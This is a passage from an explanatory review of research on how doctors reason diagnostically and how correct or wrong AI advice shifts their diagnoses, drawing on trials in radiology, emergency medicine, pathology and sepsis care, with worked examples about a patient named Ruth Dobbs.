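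Neither experiment assigned knowledge at random, and residents who know more may differ in other ways. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* avoids this problem by randomly assigning residents to practise comparing look-alike diseases, which made them less susceptible to bias a week later. Overlapping teams ran all three experiments, so an experiment by a different group would add more evidence than a fourth by this one. Availability bias is also hard to induce reliably in experiments. Across all 62 residents, the earlier cases did not significantly increase errors, and *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* failed to reproduce the effect in other residents.

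In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) state the position most broadly, attributing errors to "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge" and not to faulty processing. The word "access" matters in Ruth's case because her doctor surely knew that surgery can cause clots, but nothing brought it to mind. The vignettes cannot test this failure of recall because they give the doctor every finding, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to think of an embolism before asking about operations.

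### Wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu extended the argument to AI in a 2026 commentary in the journal NEJM AI. They were responding to a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians received wrong AI advice, and argued that the harm from such advice resembles the harm from any other wrong information. If so, a mistaken AI summary is the same kind of problem as a mistaken referral letter or a mislabelled blood sample, and automation bias adds little to the explanation.

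Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested part of this claim in an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

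Radiologists did about 40 percent better at diagnosis with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38 percent better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group, even though radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI.

These results support the commentary's comparison between AI and human sources. Because Gaube and colleagues had no group working without advice, the results do not show how much harm the wrong advice did. The gap could come partly from good advice raising scores. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, so the source may sometimes matter.

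An AI and a colleague may not be equally risky in a hospital, even if a single piece of advice from either does the same harm. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may present its answer first. A colleague can also express doubt and answer questions. Wrong information may affect doctors in the same way from either source, but an AI can deliver it earlier and to far more of them.

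### When deference is reasonable

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases. A doctor picks the right one 75 percent of the time and an AI 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 such cases, they disagree in 300:

- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 225 cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.75 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 75 cases.

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the AI is therefore three times as likely to be right (225 cases against 75). A doctor who knows nothing else about the case should accept its answer. Doing so corrects 225 errors but causes 75 *negative consultations*, in which a person gives up a correct judgement for a wrong one after seeing advice. Total errors fall from 250 to 100. An experiment that shows such a doctor only the 75 bad cases would make a sensible policy look like gullibility.

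The 3 to 1 odds in the AI's favour depend on how accurate it is for the kind of case in question. If an intake program has no question about surgery, its accuracy for patients with clots after an operation may be far below 90 percent. At 60 percent, the odds would favour the doctor by 2 to 1. The doctor also needs an opinion that did not come from the AI. If the doctor and the AI tend to misdiagnose the same patients, so that both are wrong in 50 cases instead of 25, the odds in a disagreement rise to 4 to 1 for the AI, but twice as many errors go unrevealed by any disagreement.

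A doctor who notices which answers are wrong can do better than one who accepts them all. The table shows four ways of handling the 300 disagreements in the original example.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Errors corrected | Negative consultations | Correct diagnoses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Accepts 80%, whether right or wrong | 180 | 60 | 870 |
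| Always accepts it | 225 | 75 | 900 |
| Accepts 92% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong | 207 | 30 | 927 |

Only the doctor in the bottom row improves on the AI, because that doctor relies on its advice more when the advice is better. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* describes two ways this can fail: over-reliance, which is adopting whatever the AI offers while ignoring one's own evaluation, and under-reliance, which is mostly ignoring its suggestions even when they are informative.

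Doctors' reliance on advice seems to depend partly on its quality. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites studies in which clinicians agreed with wrong AI advice less often than with correct advice, and others in which experts were harder to mislead. In the X-ray experiment, physicians rated inaccurate advice lower and were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. Yet 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice.

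Doctors seem to be worse at judging a program's overall reliability. Few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that the AI was failing. Clinicians can also trust a program too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports studies in which their trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was still performing within the expected range.

A good early record makes it harder to judge whether an AI's next suggestion is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions on mammograms, supposedly from an AI, before any wrong ones. Their early trust was reasonable, since someone who knew nothing else about the program could put the chance that the next suggestion was correct at about 92 percent. When wrong suggestions followed, the least experienced readers rated 19.8 percent of those mammograms correctly,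 and the most experienced only 45.5 percent.

Poor tracking alone does not prove bias, because a doctor may lack the information or knowledge needed to reject a wrong answer. To show bias, a trial would have to include the deciding finding in the patient's file and check separately that the doctor knew what it meant, as Mamede and colleagues did with their knowledge tests. If Ruth's senior physician had read about the knee operation, could explain why surgery causes clots, and still signed off on heart failure because the AI had proposed it, missing knowledge would not explain the error.

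## The case for closer joint work or for separate roles

Other researchers see AI as a remedy for premature closure. They accept that doctors who use AI often do no better than doctors who don't, but blame the way doctors and AI have worked together. Some want doctors and AI to compare their reasoning in a structured way. Others want to divide the work, so that an AI handles some cases alone and doctors handle the rest.

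Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, bases the case for AI on the limits of human memory. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and lose them after 10 to 20 seconds unless they rehearse them. Ruth Dobbs's doctor already had to keep her pulse, oxygen level, tablets, BNP and X-ray in mind before considering any alternative to heart failure. A program can compare a long list of diagnoses with every new finding, and it doesn't get tired. Greengrass proposes making the program a "collaborative partner" that adapts to the doctor's reasoning, but concedes that LLMs can do poorly on uncleaned real-world data.

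Memory explains only part of Ruth's case, because her doctor never heard about the knee operation. An AI could have helped her only by prompting somebody to ask.

### The trial behind both proposals

Both proposals draw on *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. They gave vignettes to 50 physicians and let a randomly chosen half use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. They scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, which is no clear improvement. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

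The physicians gained little from a tool that could outscore them. They may have trusted their own diagnoses too much or not known how to question the AI. The researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own without any training.

Supporters of joint work conclude that doctors need a method for using AI as well as access to it. Supporters of separate roles suspect that the doctor's involvement sometimes lowers the score. The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for separate roles in a 2025 New York Times essay, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine*. They wrote of growing evidence that "A.I. is outperforming doctors, even when they use it as a tool". They also wanted medical schools to teach doctors when to rely on AI and when to trust their own judgement, so they did not rule out joint work.

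### Results for AI working alone

Newer models have done better than GPT-4. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model, partly on real emergency cases. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so its staff had decided what to ask and what to write down.

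Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), chooses its own questions. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system can then ask about the history or examination, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper has the full case report and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. A second LLM grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as correct, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

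*Science* published the latest results on October 22, 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the difficult cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

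Part of the gap comes from the choice of physicians and cases. All 21 physicians in the 2025 version of the study were generalists working alone, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The journal also selects cases for their difficulty. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have.

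### How an AI could reopen a closed diagnosis

MAI-DxO is a single LLM that plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks tests that distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence that contradicts the leading diagnosis, and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. The other two watch costs and check the panel's work for consistency.

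Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model's hypotheses included poisons available in a hospital from the first round, and its questions covered hand sanitizer before it ordered any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

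Another of their cases starts like Ruth's. A 63-year-old woman was breathless and had swollen legs, and one of the panel's first five questions was about surgery and other procedures. The panel later ranked an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease first and ordered a cheap blood test for it. The result was normal, so the panel moved that diagnosis to third place and ordered a biopsy to look for a different disease. The case illustrates the method but is weak evidence that it works, because the blood result was not in the published report. The Gatekeeper, which has access to the final diagnosis, generated it, as it does whenever the report lacks a finding.

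An AI could help Ruth's doctor in two similar ways, by listing neglected alternatives or by criticizing the diagnosis of heart failure. A list that includes pulmonary embolism helps a doctor who hasn't thought of it. A doctor who has considered an embolism and dismissed it needs criticism instead, such as that Ruth's BNP is always high, her lungs are clear, and her file doesn't record whether she has had an operation. The last point matters most because somebody has to go back to Ruth to settle it.

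The scores give limited support to this idea. The panel cut the average cost of o3's tests by 40 percent, but its improvement in accuracy, from 78.6 to 81.9 percent, was not statistically significant. Most weaker models gained more accuracy. After reading a selection of cases, Nori and colleagues thought that o3 alone tended to anchor on first impressions, while the panel often looked for contrary evidence. But they compared the whole panel with no panel, so the scores don't show how much Dr. Challenger contributed.

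In these tests, the AI was also criticising its own reasoning and could act on the criticism at once. A doctor can ignore criticism, as the attending physician did when two residents questioned the X-ray in the tuberculosis case. The AI may also have little to criticise if it has already adopted the doctor's view, as it often did in the exchanges that Bihorac cites. In structured collaboration, the doctor and the AI would therefore each record a diagnosis and reasons before seeing the other's. Researchers have since run a trial on whether it matters who goes first.

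### The argument for separate roles

If an AI is more accurate alone than with a doctor, the doctor must be overruling more of its correct answers than wrong ones. Supporters of separate roles would let the AI handle the cases where it is more accurate alone and give doctors more time for the rest. Their argument doesn't require the AI to be better at everything, as an example with invented figures shows.

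Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have common problems and all the important facts on file, while the other 300 have files that lack a deciding fact. The AI is right in 95 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. Doctors are right in 90 percent of the first group. They are right in 80 percent of the second because they sometimes discover the missing fact by talking to the patient.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Correct, common problems (700) | Correct, missing fact (300) | Total correct |
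|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| Doctors alone | 630 | 240 | 870 |
| AI takes the first group, doctors the second | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| The same, but a fifth of each group is in the wrong place | 658 | 228 | 886 |

Dividing the work gives the best result even when a fifth of the patients in each group go to the wrong place. If more than about 37 percent did, doctors alone would do better.

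The weak point is the sorting, because a program that sorts patients by their files cannot easily identify the 300 whose files lack the deciding fact. If it identifies none of them, all 1,000 patients go to the AI and the total falls to 845, which is worse than having no AI. Ruth's file looks like that of any heart patient who has missed her tablets, so she would go to the AI, and no doctor would have the chance to ask about her knee.

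Separate roles are easier to defend where the AI has the same evidence as the doctor, as it does with screening images. Some screening programmes already divide the work. There is much less evidence for breathless patients in an emergency department. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80 percent of emergency cases correctly, compared with 47 percent for physicians, but that leaves one diagnosis in five wrong, and with separate roles nobody would review it.

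### What simulated cases leave out

The high scores may also depend on facts that a real doctor would have to work for. The Gatekeeper's answers are accurate, complete and in clinical language, whereas a real patient might forget an operation, wrongly blame their heart or deny drinking hand sanitizer. The opening sentences of a case can also give away findings. Those about the 63-year-old woman mentioned thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels, which somebody must have found on a scan.

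Models do much worse when they have little information. In a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, every LLM failed on more than 80 percent of the differential diagnoses but on fewer than 40 percent of the final ones, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*. A list can be wrong in more ways than a single answer, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, Rao concluded that the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". According to a summary by M3 Global Research, they also settled on a diagnosis prematurely, when several were still possible. If so, AI may need the same remedy for premature closure as doctors do.

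In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji thinks real triage is the decisive test for AI that deals directly with patients, and that human clinicians are still better at it. They learn in training to diagnose from incomplete and disorganised information.

Developers of the newer systems share some of this criticism. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters (Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*), criticising the multiple-choice tests that researchers used for earlier models. Microsoft says its system has to choose its own questions. *DxDirector* describes a smaller model built for the same purpose, which starts from a vague complaint and directs the whole diagnosis. These designs test whether an AI asks the right question, which Ruth's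 intake program failed to do, but not whether a frightened or forgetful patient gives a useful answer.

Microsoft plans to test that with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients in the emergency waiting room will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. EconoTimes reported in October that the company had given no start date.

### Certified software that saved time

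The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM that is already on the market. European regulators have cleared it for medical diagnosis, according to RheumNow. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and his colleagues gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries. The physicians first made a diagnosis without help. One group then used Prof. Valmed, while the other could use any resource except LLMs, according to the registry entry copied by Syfrah.

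| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

In Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who used Prof. Valmed and those who used an ordinary search both improved their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, but the Prof. Valmed group took less than half the time. That group also rated the quality of the support more highly, even though they were no more accurate. The paper also reports overconfidence and over-reliance on the AI.

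Supporters of AI can reply that this program wasn't very accurate. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the program alone was right in 33.3 percent of cases, the same score as the physicians who used it. The result therefore can't be used to predict what would happen with a system that clearly outperforms doctors. In Goh's trial, by contrast, the AI did much better than the physicians, yet they gained little from using it. Hospitals could use the time the program saves to question patients more thoroughly, but only if they don't fill it with more appointments.

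The argument that doctors and AI need a better way of working together is less convincing here. The physicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the program's answer, as many supporters of joint work recommend, yet they did no better than the physicians who searched for themselves. However, the trial did not require them to compare their reasons with the program's, and the program's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 47.6 percent of cases. Physicians who always recognised it there would have been right at least that often, but they would have needed to know which findings distinguish the three diseases.

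## How far a wrong AI answer moves a doctor's diagnosis

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI answer may have changed her mind because of it, or she might have made the same mistake on her own. To tell which, researchers need to know what she would have said without the AI's answer. Some ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's. Others compare doctors who saw a wrong answer with doctors who saw a correct one or none. The size of the measured effect depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the doctors' behaviour.

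### Two measures of influence

When doctors choose between categories, such as heart failure and embolism, researchers can count negative consultations. When doctors give a number, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

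Suppose Ruth Dobbs's doctor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that heart failure explains her breathlessness. An AI's estimate is 70 percent, and the doctor settles on 55 percent. The doctor has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the AI, 1 if the doctor had adopted its estimate, and −0.5 if the doctor had reacted against it and gone down to 25 percent. If the AI's estimate had also been 40 percent, the formula would divide by zero, so it cannot measure the effect of advice that confirms what a doctor already thinks.

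A weight above zero can be reasonable. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best policy is to average them, which gives a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) lists some typical values from earlier research. On average, people move about 30 percent of the way towards advice, which is less than they should if the advice is good. One set of experiments with advice from algorithms found a weight of about 0.45, and a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help found 0.54.

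Giving the same weight to a wrong AI answer can be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever she puts the chance of an embolism above 10 percent, and an AI wrongly puts it at 5 percent. If she moves halfway to the AI's estimate, a starting estimate of 25 percent falls to 15 percent and she still orders the scan, but a starting estimate of 14 percent falls to 9.5 percent and she doesn't. A count of negative consultations would include only the second case, although she gave the AI's answer the same weight in both.

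### Specialists who judged first

Rosbach and colleagues used both measures in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with a working AI program's predictions on the screen. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

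The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one common genetic test to be reliable. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert moved the estimate across that threshold to agree with it. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38, so negative consultations made up about 7 percent of the 560 estimates. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though the estimates improved on average.

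For the weight of advice, Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

relative reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

For Ruth's doctor this also gives 0.5, and the two formulas agree whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. They differ when a doctor moves away from the advice. The doctor who went down to 25 percent would score 0.25 instead of −0.5, as if she had partly followed the AI. The experts' average score was 0.51. A statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure gave the two nearly equal weights, 0.55 and 0.44.

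These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Anyone who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers, and the second formula counts any difference as reliance on the AI. Some experts near the 25 percent threshold would have crossed it anyway. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens, but all 28 experts had the AI the second time.

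The experts gave more weight to good advice than to bad. In the statistical model, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The screen marked the cells that the AI had detected, so an expert could compare the marks with the tissue. Part of the difference may again come from looking twice, since a second estimate that happens to be better will also be closer to a good prediction. But even bad predictions influenced the experts' estimates.

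To study time pressure, the researchers gave the experts ten seconds for half of the images. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 each. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to establish a difference. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically significant but small increase. If the advice is 30 points away from the first estimate, this moves the final estimate less than two points further toward it. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting.

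More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted the experts into four bands by years of practice, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band, so those with more than 15 years relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five. This estimate is rough because only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band. Experts who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them confident. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced doctors may also make too little use of correct advice.

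### Few cases, but a large share of the chances

A rate of 7 percent is in line with the 6 to 11 percent that Rosbach and colleagues quote from a 2012 review of older decision-support software. These rates look low partly because they are shares of all cases, including the many in which a negative consultation was impossible because the AI was right or the doctor was already wrong.

*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much a wrong AI answer affects a doctor's diagnosis. Plaques are deposits in the walls of arteries, and those in the neck can cause strokes. Four radiologists read the written reports of MRI scans from 200 patients and assigned each of the patient's two neck arteries to one of six classes. They did this first without AI and later with each of two LLMs, a small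 one (Qwen3-8B) and a much larger one (DeepSeek-R1).

The radiologists were much more accurate with AI. The two junior radiologists classified 61.75 percent of the arteries correctly on their own, 83.12 percent with the small model and 87.75 percent with the large one. The two senior radiologists improved from 77 percent to 87.5 percent with the small model and 92.25 percent with the large one. Among the juniors' 800 readings, 33 (4.1 percent) were right without AI and wrong with it. At least six times as many must have been wrong without AI and right with it.

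The juniors were right on their own in only 494 of the 800 readings, and the AI was right about most of those too. On the study's full set of patients, the large model alone misclassified 12.6 percent of the arteries and the small one 18.5 percent. If the models were wrong equally often on the 494, the juniors would have seen a wrong answer from the large model in about 62 of those readings, or from the small model in about 91. The 33 readings would then be between about a third and a half of the cases in which a junior could have abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. The true share could be higher, because the arteries that juniors classified correctly were probably easier for the AI too.

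With an AI, a junior radiologist made far fewer mistakes in total but often gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Most of these errors were in borderline cases, where the report was ambiguous or the classes overlap. The most common was moving an artery into the highest-risk class when it belonged one class lower. The radiologists saw only text, and their answers counted as right when they matched what experts concluded from the same text, so the study cannot show how radiologists would behave with the scans in front of them. They also always read without the AI first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

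### Errors planted in an AI's advice

Wrong AI answers are hard to study with real software because good software is seldom wrong, so Qazi and colleagues inserted errors deliberately. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference works. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received erroneous recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

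According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the physicians had to name three possible diagnoses for each case, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely, and propose up to three next steps. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
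|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences are larger than simple subtraction gives because they come from a statistical model. They are also averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the other three. Participants did not have to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent did. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger.

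Qazi's trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups used it. The comparison group received advice without planted errors. As in Gaube's X-ray experiment, some or all of the gap may therefore come from help that the comparison group got and the group with flawed advice missed. In Goh's trial, physicians without an LLM had a median score of 74 percent, close to the 73.3 percent of Qazi's physicians with flawed advice. The two trials used different vignettes and physicians, so the similar scores prove nothing about Qazi's trial, but they show why a third group without AI would have been useful.

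The trial measures how much errors in an AI that physicians already use worsen their diagnoses, which is a practical question for a hospital that has installed one. The course did not fully protect the physicians, and whether it protected them partly is unknown because the trial had no untrained group. Researchers dispute whether "automation bias" is the right name for the effect. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce it.

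### Wrong advice compared with no advice

People who distrust late review predict that a wrong AI answer leaves doctors worse off than no answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023. According to Physician's Weekly, 457 clinicians read vignettes of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to get enough oxygen, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They first read two vignettes without AI, then six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had systematically biased.

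Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that, compared with vignettes without AI, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions. Because the loss was larger than the gain, at these rates an AI with this kind of error would have to be right in about 72 percent of cases for its users to be as accurate as they were without it.

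The explanations were images showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images for the biased model highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who recognized this would have had good reason to reject the prediction, but the explanations did not restore the lost accuracy.

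Doctors faced a similar problem long before LLMs, with EKG machines that print an interpretation. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) tested how wrong interpretations affected the treatment choices of 105 residents. By then, researchers already knew that such errors were common and made physicians' own readings worse.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined ordinary care in a Swedish region, where software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders in 988 patients. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Primary care doctors left the mistake uncorrected in 36 of the 89, or 40 percent, and 12 patients received blood thinners they didn't need. The doctors had the electrocardiogram tracing itself, so they had the evidence needed to correct the software. However, some of them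 might have misread the tracing even without the software, and the researchers had to rely on what the doctors wrote in the records.

Experience seems to matter a great deal when AI raises a false alarm on an image. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The least experienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, perhaps because the early suggestions were correct and the radiologists had come to trust them.

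The following table separates studies that compare wrong advice with correct advice from those that compare wrong advice with no advice. It includes *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a study of a program that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children.

| Study | Comparison | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, least experienced | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
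| Mammograms, most experienced | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Autism | Correct advice | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Aneurysm false alarms, least experienced | No AI | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Aneurysm false alarms, most experienced | No AI | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Respiratory failure (Jabbour) | No AI | Baseline | 11.3 points below baseline |

The mammogram and autism figures combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so they are upper limits on the harm unless good advice also misled people. The aneurysm study made a fair comparison and found equally large harm, but only among inexperienced readers, and it had just 30 readings in each group.

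Doctors may follow advice they doubt, so trust ratings alone are a poor guide to what people do with advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on an AI image classifier and relied on it more when it was right. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, while the nurses judged short primary care cases.

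### Sepsis doctors who improved on bad advice

The researchers in these experiments mostly asked whether people accepted or rejected an AI's answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that critical care physicians often did neither. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can lower blood pressure too far to supply the organs. Physicians treat the low pressure with fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both, and too much of either can harm the patient.

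The researchers used an AI system that finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, calculates their death rate under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest rate. In records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case where doctors would most want help, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems.

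Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complex cases and recruited 228 US physicians, each of whom decided on treatment for four to six of them. The physicians chose from 14 to 16 plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers called the top-rated plan or plans for each case optimal. Every physician decided one case without AI. For the others, each physician received advice in one of three formats:

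| Advice format | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| Recommended Treatment (one plan) | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider (two or three plans) | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid (one to three plans) | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received a single recommendation did best, and significantly better than those who received a list of plans to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less direct formats to protect physicians from bad advice by making them think for themselves. Some physicians who saw several options complained that the AI gave conflicting suggestions with similar confidence. The researchers think the simpler format left physicians more attention for the patient.

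Without AI, the physicians chose an optimal plan 47.1 percent of the time, which accounts for about 15 points of the 24.5-point gap between 56.3 and 31.8 percent. The other nine points might be a benefit of the AI, but the difference from unaided physicians was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that poor advice in this format did not make the physicians' decisions worse on average, unlike the wrong predictions in Jabbour's trial.

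#### How they adapted the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues used the grid to detect partial acceptance. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the AI's plan on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose adjacent plans 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for unaided physicians in the same cases. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.7 percent for unaided physicians. On its own, the rise under poor advice could be due to chance, but the difference between that rise and the fall under good advice was clear.

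Physicians tended to accept the AI's advice on fluids and change its advice on vasopressors. In one case, physicians who had seen the recommendation were 18 percentage points more likely to withhold fluids but add a vasopressor, a plan close to the AI's but not identical. When the advice was poor, plans close to the AI's were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. A physician who moved part of the way towards the AI's plan could therefore end up with a better plan than either the AI's or her own first idea. A study that recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would count this as rejection, although the weight of advice would be between 0 and 1.

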